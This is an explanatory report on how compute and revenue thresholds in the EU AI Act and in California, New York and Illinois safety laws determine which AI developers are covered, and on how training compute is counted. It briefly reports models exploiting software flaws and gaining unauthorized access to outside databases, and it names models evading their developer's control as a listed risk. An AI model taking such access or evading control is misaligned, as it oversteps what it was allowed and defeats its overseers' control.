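# Compute and revenue thresholds that decide which AI developers must follow safety laws

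## What safety mandates require and why laws exempt some developers

Safety laws for advanced artificial intelligence apply to the few companies that build the largest general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. The European Union's AI Act obligations for general-purpose models apply from August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois enacted its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in 2026. Each law contains safety mandates, which are legal duties for developers to assess, reduce, disclose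 or report severe risks from their models.

Most developers fall outside the mandates because each law's duties begin only above a coverage threshold. The threshold is usually measured in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The state laws set it at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and reserve the heavier duties for companies with large revenues. The European threshold is 10^25. A company above a threshold may have compliance costs that a competitor below it avoids.

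### Why a developer hesitates to pay alone

Safety work takes money and time, and much of its benefit goes to people other than the developer who pays for it. In a hypothetical market, two developers each earn $10 billion a year from similar models. Thorough safety work costs $1 billion, and a developer who skips it while its rival does it can release sooner and take $2 billion of the rival's revenue. If both do the work, each keeps $9 billion. If only one does, it keeps $7 billion and the other keeps $12 billion. If neither does, each keeps $10 billion and the public bears the added risk. Each developer therefore keeps $3 billion more by skipping the work, whatever the other does.

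A law that binds both developers leaves each $1 billion poorer than in the careless case, and neither falls behind the other. A developer willing to give up $2 billion for safety, but not $3 billion, would refuse to act alone but welcome the law. If the law binds only the first developer, that developer again ends up with $7 billion and the other with $12 billion.

Leading developers describe their own position in similar terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), warns that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. In February 2026, the same reasoning led the company to drop its earlier commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in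 place. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund regret the loss of that commitment but accept that the collective action problem is real. They also point out that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

OpenAI similarly explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though only after confirming that the risks have really changed and announcing the adjustment publicly. Such statements call for some caution, since a company that wants to spend less on safety could use a careless rival as an excuse. Still, two leading developers have written their competitors' conduct into their safety plans, which is hard to explain if that conduct does not matter to them.

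When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it argued that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. With the law, all of them would have to disclose, and they could compete on other things. Anthropic had an interest in the bill because it already did most of what the bill would require. But a law meant to level the playing field is supposed to require the least change from developers that already follow such practices.

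### The alignment tax and the cost of paperwork

The Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* defines the term as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, meaning roughly that it pursues the aims its developers intend, compared with building an unaligned one. This includes developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money. The tax could be zero, which would leave no reason to release an unaligned system, or so high that alignment makes the system useless, which would leave a choice between an unaligned system and none. It presumably falls somewhere between. The idea extends easily to any expense, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a model safer, including from filters that block questions about weapons.

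The AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. Developers can find alignment methods that reduce it, or someone can find a way to get it paid. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* lists coordination that allows a whole group to pay as one such way. A safety mandate coordinates developers in this way and penalizes those that don't comply.

Compliance cost is what a covered developer spends to meet a mandate. Much of it goes to paperwork, such as drafting documents, filing reports and paying lawyers and auditors. It includes the alignment tax only where the mandate requires safety work the developer would not otherwise do.

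Some companies keep their own safety policies separate from the documents they write to comply with the law. OpenAI manages severe risks under its Preparedness Framework and has published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet California's act and the European code of practice. OpenAI explains that only the second document depends on legal compute thresholds. Anthropic also handles statutory requirements in separate compliance frameworks. For companies like these, a large part of the added cost may be the second set of documents. A rival that has never tested its models for dangerous capabilities has to build the tests as well as write about them. The same law therefore costs that rival more, which reduces the competitive advantage it had from not testing.

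### The main duties

The central duty in the state laws is to publish a risk framework. SB 53, reproduced by the legal database AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places this duty on any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The company must write, publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help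 with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

Model evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities and behavior. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires it directly. American state laws address it indirectly. A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it assesses its models, and when it releases a new one, it must publish summaries of the assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

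Covered developers must report safety incidents to a public authority. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's law allow 72 hours. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European rules also require reports of serious incidents.

Security duties mainly concern a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. European law requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. The state laws require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights.

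The newest duty is an independent audit, which Illinois is the first U.S. state to require of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Starting January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year and give it access to unredacted documents. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

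Some laws exempt developers below a threshold from the more expensive work on severe risk but still impose other duties on them. A California frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. In Europe, every provider of a general-purpose model must have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

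Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says SB 53 levels the playing field because much of it codifies what major companies already claim to do. That seems right for disclosure, since the California and New York legislatures both found that voluntary reporting had been uneven, and a common rule corrects this. It is less clear that the state laws equalize the alignment tax among the companies they cover. They let each developer choose its own risk thresholds and protections, then require it to follow them. Two companies can comply fully while one spends several times as much on safety as the other, and the company with the less demanding framework has fewer commitments it could violate. European law goes further because it makes mitigating systemic risk a duty in itself.

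### Why most developers are exempt

In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature says it wanted a law that would follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." The focus on advanced systems assumes that severe harm is most likely to come from them. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, observe that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented concerns: models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A less advanced model that cannot write competent code is unlikely to do either.

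However, capability is hard to measure before a model exists, and legislators need something they can measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends training compute as the best available stand-in. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Each relationship is imprecise, so the paper treats compute as only a crude proxy for risk. It concludes that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve testing, and that the test results should then determine most of the protections a developer must adopt.

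The second half of the legislature's aim concerns fixed costs. A risk framework takes about as much effort to write at a company with fifty employees as at one with ten thousand. If the documents and the audit together cost $4 million a year (an invented figure), they take 0.04% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Even without a revenue test, compute thresholds give small companies some protection, because large-scale training is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, ten times as much as for 10^25. Few small firms could pay that much. But as computing power gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually reaches less wealthy developers.

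Regulators can oversee only so many developers, because few people can review safety frameworks and incident reports well and recognize a poor risk assessment. A lower threshold covers more companies and leaves the same staff less time for each. New York charges large frontier developers proportionate shares of its new office's running costs, which helps with the budget but doesn't by itself increase the supply of qualified reviewers.

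Exemption from these laws does not mean that a developer is harmless. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

### Two kinds of error at the line

Any single threshold will misclassify some models. A threshold is over-inclusive when it covers a model that poses little severe risk. Suppose a large publisher trains a general-purpose model on scanned newspapers, using outdated methods and 2 × 10^26 operations. The model writes pleasant prose but is very poor at chemistry and programming. The publisher must still produce a framework for catastrophic risks that its model could hardly cause.

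Under-inclusion means missing a model that does pose such a risk. Suppose a laboratory uses better methods to train a model with only 6 × 10^25 operations, and the model finds software flaws as well as the best models on the market. The frontier duties in the American state laws would not apply to the laboratory, although its model would exceed the European threshold. Raising a threshold exempts more publishers but also misses more laboratories. Under-inclusion is the more serious error for competition, because the laboratory sells to the same customers as the covered developers and the publisher probably does not.

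How a laboratory might end up below the threshold depends on the stages a model goes through. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data, usually by predicting the next piece of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually with far less compute, to suit it to a task or a style of answer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training strengthens whatever earned high scores. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it gains some of the stronger model's ability without repeating all of its training. Inference is running a finished model to answer questions or carry out work. It also uses compute, sometimes a great deal when the model reasons at length before answering.

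A threshold based on training compute treats these stages unequally. Every threshold therefore raises the questions of whether it equalizes costs among frontier competitors, the companies whose models compete for the same customers at the highest level of ability, and which developers it exempts. An exempt start-up with a weak model takes little business from anyone. But a developer that nearly matches frontier models through distillation, fine-tuning another developer's model or more efficient training may also be exempt, and it can undercut the companies that bear the cost of compliance.

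## How training compute is counted

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single arithmetic step on numbers stored in a format that allows fractions. The count is the total number of operations, not the number per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an A100, an Nvidia chip used in AI data centers, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs at full speed for a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 530,000 A100s to reach 10^26 operations in a week.

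### Why legislators chose compute

The main argument for using compute is that prediction error falls as compute rises, in regular patterns called scaling laws. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, cites a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs were clearly associated with lower error. Compute helps predict average performance across many tasks, but it is unreliable for predicting performance on any single task. This matters to a legislator worried about biological weapons, who cares about a few specific tasks.

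Compute can also be estimated before a model is trained, whereas capability tests need a trained model and users cannot be counted until the model is released. A large run ties up thousands of expensive chips, so developers plan it carefully. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before the main run begins whether it will pass a threshold. To avoid regulation, a developer could lower its model's score on a particular benchmark without making the product much worse. Cutting compute is less attractive because, with the same methods, it produces a weaker model.

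Authorities in the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Large training runs are in principle hard to hide, because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses, and for how long, without seeing the model. But developers could spread a run over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulates this and finds that reaching the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP over ordinary 100-megabit connections would cost about three times as much as training in one place, which a determined developer might pay.

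A secret training run seems unlikely at a company that sells its model to the public. Many employees would know about it, and outsiders might notice that the model performed too well for its declared compute. A declared total that omits some of the compute is a more likely problem and much harder to spot.

### A first filter and its weak point

Heim and Koessler support using compute as a first filter, but they argue that such a crude measure should trigger only duties that impose a fairly small burden if the model turns out to be harmless, such as notifying a regulator and testing for dangerous capabilities. They also allow for some precautions before the test results are in, such as tight security for the model's weights, as long as the developer can relax them if the model proves safe enough. Other fields already work this way. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, for example, begins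 an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before studying the site thoroughly.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to work. Hooker points out that Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) easily outperformed Falcon 180B (180 billion). On one public leaderboard, the best scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Better data and methods made the difference. Hooker also cites estimates that some improvements made after the main training run raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A threshold also treats two models trained with the same total compute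 as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training.

Some of this evidence concerns model size rather than compute, and a small model can use more compute than a larger one if it trains on enough text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and another with 3.8 billion that took 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model trained on about eleven times as much text. But the trend Hooker describes is real, and the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling.

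Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay neglects the limited role a threshold should have. If crossing it leads only to closer examination, an error can be corrected later. Testing can clear a harmless model above the threshold, so the reply deals well with that kind of error. But it does little about a dangerous model below the threshold, which nobody has to test unless the regulator can bring it under the rules in some other way, as the European Commission can.

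Heim and Koessler also expected post-training methods to improve gradually and not let models skip whole generations. The later study by Erben and colleagues, including Heim, however, concludes that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, although compute is still the best proxy available before release. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about what role training compute thresholds should play. Hooker seems to have been right that the link between compute and capability would shift. But the essay's alternative, an index that combines several measures of performance, would need a trained model, so it could not give a regulator the same early notice.

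### Two ways to estimate the total

The Commission's guidelines describe two methods. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The architecture-based method starts from the design of the model. For large language models of the usual kind, the guidelines give an approximation:

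C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6PD, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (the words or pieces of words that the model processes). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes roughly two operations, and the backward pass, in which the training software works out how each parameter should change, takes about four more.

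Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of each text, but Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, which is only slightly higher.

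DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs an adjustment. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters, those that work on a given token. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion of them and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

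This is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Using all 671 billion of the model's parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, well above the European threshold. The lower total is correct because it counts the operations the chips performed, including those for each expert whenever tokens pass through it. But the guidelines give the formula only for dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token, so a developer of a mixture-of-experts model has to know how to adapt it.

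The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second, and U is utilization, the share of that peak they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and utilization of 50%, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

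The same formula can check whether a declared total is plausible. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilization of 40%, the chips would take about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as the usual length of a large run.

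Chips can typically perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training finishes sooner and pays less but doesn't lower its total. It must use the 8-bit peak speed in the formula, because with the 16-bit speed it would report about half the true amount.

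The two methods often disagree, by a factor of about 1.4 on average in the 23 comparisons that Erben and colleagues examined. A difference of that size would not move Llama 3.1 405B across either threshold, but it could move a model that is close to one. For example, estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25 for the same model fall on either side of the European threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both figures and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is about 9.5 × 10^24. The Commission instead accepts a single estimate by any method, if the developer documents its assumptions and judges the figure accurate to within 30%. With that margin, a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 might have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25.

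### What belongs in the total

The totals these formulas produce depend on which activities developers count. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the law's articles, includes computation for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning." The annex to the Commission's guidelines builds on this with a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and then lists exceptions.

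California's definition, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, includes compute from the first training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant changes the developer makes to an existing model. It doesn't mention synthetic data or discarded runs.

Both definitions cover fine-tuning, which Heim and Koessler wanted to leave out. They argued in 2024 that scaling laws described only pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, and that remeasuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical. The second reason has weakened. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the AI Act was drafted, but developers now rely heavily on later stages that can use a great deal of compute.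 Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. They recommend counting all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters.

Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count because the model has to produce many attempts before training can strengthen the good ones. Producing an attempt takes compute but changes no parameters. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues calculate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to train on it, so a count of parameter updates alone would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

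The Commission's general rule covers the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, since they contribute to the model's capabilities. It is less clear whether the compute used to score those attempts counts. Developers often score them with a second model, called a reward model. The annex excludes the compute used to train the reward model but doesn't mention the compute used to run it. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the Commission's hardware formula and includes the 32 chips that scored answers throughout each reinforcement learning stage. A competitor might leave such chips out and report a lower total for the same work. California's definition explicitly includes reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether generating or scoring attempts counts.

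Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including any samples they discard. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the best. Developers do not have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

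Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, although they acknowledge that Recital 111 suggests it should count. They want the rules to treat a company that makes its own data like one that acquires it elsewhere. The Commission's rule applies to private synthetic data regardless of who made it, but a buyer may not know how much compute the seller used. A developer that generates its own data does know, so in practice its total may be higher.

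Europe mostly exempts discarded training runs from the compute count. Developers train many experimental models to find out which methods work before they begin the main run. The annex excludes compute that improves the final model only through the lessons people learn from it, as well as failed experiments with synthetic data. This is practical, since otherwise a company might have to count years of research toward one model. It also favors developers with large research budgets. They can spend heavily to find a more efficient training method, which lowers the total for their next model, and the compute used to find it isn't counted.

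An invented model shows how much these choices matter:

| Activity | Operations | EU guidelines | California's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2 × 10^25 | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Discarded experiments | 3 × 10^25 | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Total | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 |

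The model is far above the European threshold however its compute is counted. In California, its status depends on how an authority or a court reads the definition. If only the named activities count, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the developer has not trained a frontier model, but it has if synthetic data also counts. The word "include" in the definition allows the broader reading, and a cautious developer would probably prepare for it.

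The same problem arises at the European threshold if every figure in the table is ten times smaller. The total under the guidelines is then 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If the developer published its synthetic data, the total would fall to 9 × 10^24 with no change to the model. Competitors could then use the data, but the developer might prefer that to the duties that come with crossing the threshold.

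The guidelines also exclude compute spent on evaluations and on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. This is sensible because a developer near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less. The guidelines exclude compute spent training the stronger "teacher" model used in distillation too, which matters more for competition. Running a model to make private training data can count in Europe, but running it for customers does not. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the compute thresholds it reviews attaches a duty to inference.

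### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The American figure of 10^26 dates from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump has since revoked. The order required developers of certain powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and red-teaming results. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, the figure was a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote a more detailed definition, which it was supposed to update regularly.

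The 10^26 threshold remained in use after the executive order that set it as a placeholder. California legislators used it in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. One version of that bill would also have covered models trained with less compute if they could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model above the threshold. The final version dropped this alternative and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the federal AI Diffusion Framework also used 10^26 to identify "controlled models". SB 53 then adopted the same number, which now helps determine who must write and follow a risk framework. That is a heavier duty than the reporting for which the number was first chosen.

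Hooker complained in 2024 that none of the policies included an explanation for its choice of threshold. Heim and Koessler plausibly suggest that the order's threshold of 10^26 was aimed at the next generation of models, since no developer had officially reported a model above it by July 2024. A government that wants early warning of unfamiliar capabilities might well set its threshold just above the compute used to train the largest existing model.

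The European threshold has a clearer stated purpose than the American one, though no detailed derivation. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that 10^25 was meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that training one at that scale cost tens of millions of euros. *Recital 111* describes the figure as an "initial threshold" that is expected to change as technology does. Erben and colleagues likewise conclude that legislators probably chose it to match the best models at the time of drafting. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twice the threshold. The European threshold was therefore low enough to cover leading models already on the market, unlike the American one, which was set to cover only their successors.

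## The EU's systemic-risk presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model if it has these capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

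The Act defines systemic risk much more broadly than California defines catastrophic risk. A systemic risk comes specifically from a model's high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the European market and can spread through the many products that use the model. The effect on the market may come from the model's reach alone, or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

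### A fixed number and a moving standard

The Act's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the standard rises as they improve, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines confirm that it is not a fixed level of capability. The compute threshold, however, stays at 10^25 FLOP unless the Commission changes it, and in 2026 the Commission described it as under review. A new model with GPT-4's compute and abilities would now be far behind the leaders, but the presumption would still apply to it. The longer the threshold stays the same, the more models it will cover that don't meet the definition, and the more important the procedure for arguing that a model should be exempt will become.

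In principle, a model below 10^25 FLOP could also qualify automatically, because Article 51 refers to benchmarks and other technical tools for evaluating capabilities. But the Commission must first specify those tools in a delegated act, a detailed rule it adopts under powers granted by the law. Until it does, according to the guidelines, developers must notify the Commission only under the compute threshold or a related rule for modified models, so a developer that gets remarkable results from 7 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to report them.

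### Notification

The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the European market under its own name. They apply even if the company offers the model for free or has its headquarters outside the EU. A Chinese or American developer becomes a provider by offering the model to Europeans through a website, an app, a cloud service or a download.

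*Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission, counted from when the model crosses the threshold or from when the provider knows that it will. The provider usually knows before the model crosses the threshold, because the Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run begins. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain the method behind it.

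A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep counting compute after release, because the Commission treats the provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it without notifying the Commission. A year later, it plans a round of reinforcement learning that will take another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The two-week notification period starts once the company knows that the total will reach 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, even though neither stage would cross the threshold on its own.

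### Arguing against the presumption

When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks. The more promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission wants benchmark results to support this, or forecasts if training has not finished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. The newspaper publisher imagined earlier would have good benchmark evidence, since its model is poor at chemistry and programming, but the model's 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twenty times the threshold, would count against it.

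A provider can also concede that its model is highly capable but argue that it presents no systemic risk. This looks much harder, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason. A company that has trained its model to refuse questions about weapons can count that training toward its duty to reduce risk, but cannot use it to avoid the duty. The rule makes sense because safeguards can fail or be removed, and an exempt company would no longer have to maintain them.

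The provider has to comply while it waits for the Commission's decision, and Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. For example, a start-up that spends a hypothetical €200,000 a month on these duties and waits five months for the Commission to accept its arguments will have spent €1 million on duties that the Commission decided its model didn't need.

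A provider that rebuts the presumption must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, for example because further training has made the model much more capable. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

This procedure makes the European threshold a little more like the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommended, except that the full set of duties applies immediately and the developer has to argue to have them lifted.

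### Designation below the threshold

The European Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as a systemic-risk model, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

The criteria are in an annex to the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission can also consider benchmark results, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. The remaining criteria are the model's impact on the European market, which is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access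 to it, and the number of ordinary registered users.

A model that passes 10,000 business users meets one criterion for systemic risk, reach, but the Commission still has to make an overall assessment before designating it. The Commission could designate even a model trained with little compute because a large part of European industry depends on it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study published by the Commission's research centre, examines this criterion.

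Because the Commission can designate capable models that were trained efficiently, designation could do a lot to equalize costs between close competitors, but it is slow. A provider whose model is above 10^25 FLOP has duties from the start, while a designated provider has them only from the day the Commission informs it of the decision. Before that, someone has to notice the model, collect evidence and make a case that could survive a court challenge. Much of the evidence, such as the number of business users and independent test results, appears only after release. An efficient rival could therefore compete without the systemic-risk duties for months, which is a long time in this market.

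A provider whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, and again six months after each refusal. The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if the provider failed to notify the Commission. The duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model qualified, and the provider risks a fine.

### The lower tier at 10^23 FLOP

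The 10^25 FLOP presumption concerns the upper of two tiers. The lower tier covers general-purpose models generally, and the Act sets no compute threshold for it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model probably belongs in the lower tier if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That amount of compute is a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold and is typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

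The 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models is only indicative. A model that transcribes speech but does nothing else well is not a general-purpose model even at 10^24 FLOP, and neither is a chess program, however much compute it uses. An unusually versatile model can qualify below 10^23 FLOP.

The two tiers carry different duties, and open-source release changes only the lower one. The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 53*, on the text of Article 55 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, and on the Commission's guidelines:

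| Duty | General-purpose model | Open-source general-purpose model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
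| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

For a model to count as open source, its provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The license must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. A research-only license does not qualify, and neither does one that requires a separate agreement once a product reaches a certain number of users. The provider may not charge for the model, though it may sell optional support.

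Open models lose their exemption above 10^25 FLOP because the exemption rests on transparency. Published weights give other companies much of the information that the documentation would have provided, but they do not make a dangerous model safer. Publishing weights also weakens the Commission's strongest remedy, ordering a provider to recall a model, because the Commission can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

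### No minimum revenue

Neither article mentions revenue. A company with no customers and thirty employees has the same list of duties as Google if its training run is large enough. Some well-funded start-ups that have not yet sold anything could afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, which the estimates given earlier put at between about $7 million and tens of millions of euros.

Small companies get some relief in how they comply. Recital 109 of the Act calls for simplified ways of complying that reflect a provider's size and aren't too expensive for small companies. The Commission promises to be collaborative and proportionate, and its guidelines offer "particular consideration" to companies that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025. Any provider can also demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures that the Commission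 accepts for this purpose. A provider that doesn't follow the code has to explain how its own measures meet the law, and can expect more questions. The code probably helps small companies more than large ones, because they have fewer lawyers to develop their own measures.

The maximum fine can take a larger share of turnover from a small company than from a large one. According to the Commission's guidelines, it is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it stays at €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces at most €300 million, or 3% of its turnover, while one with a turnover of €20 million faces at most €15 million, or 75%. The Commission would be unlikely to ruin a small company over a late document.

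Providers also have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. This extension mostly helps established developers.

### The rules in practice

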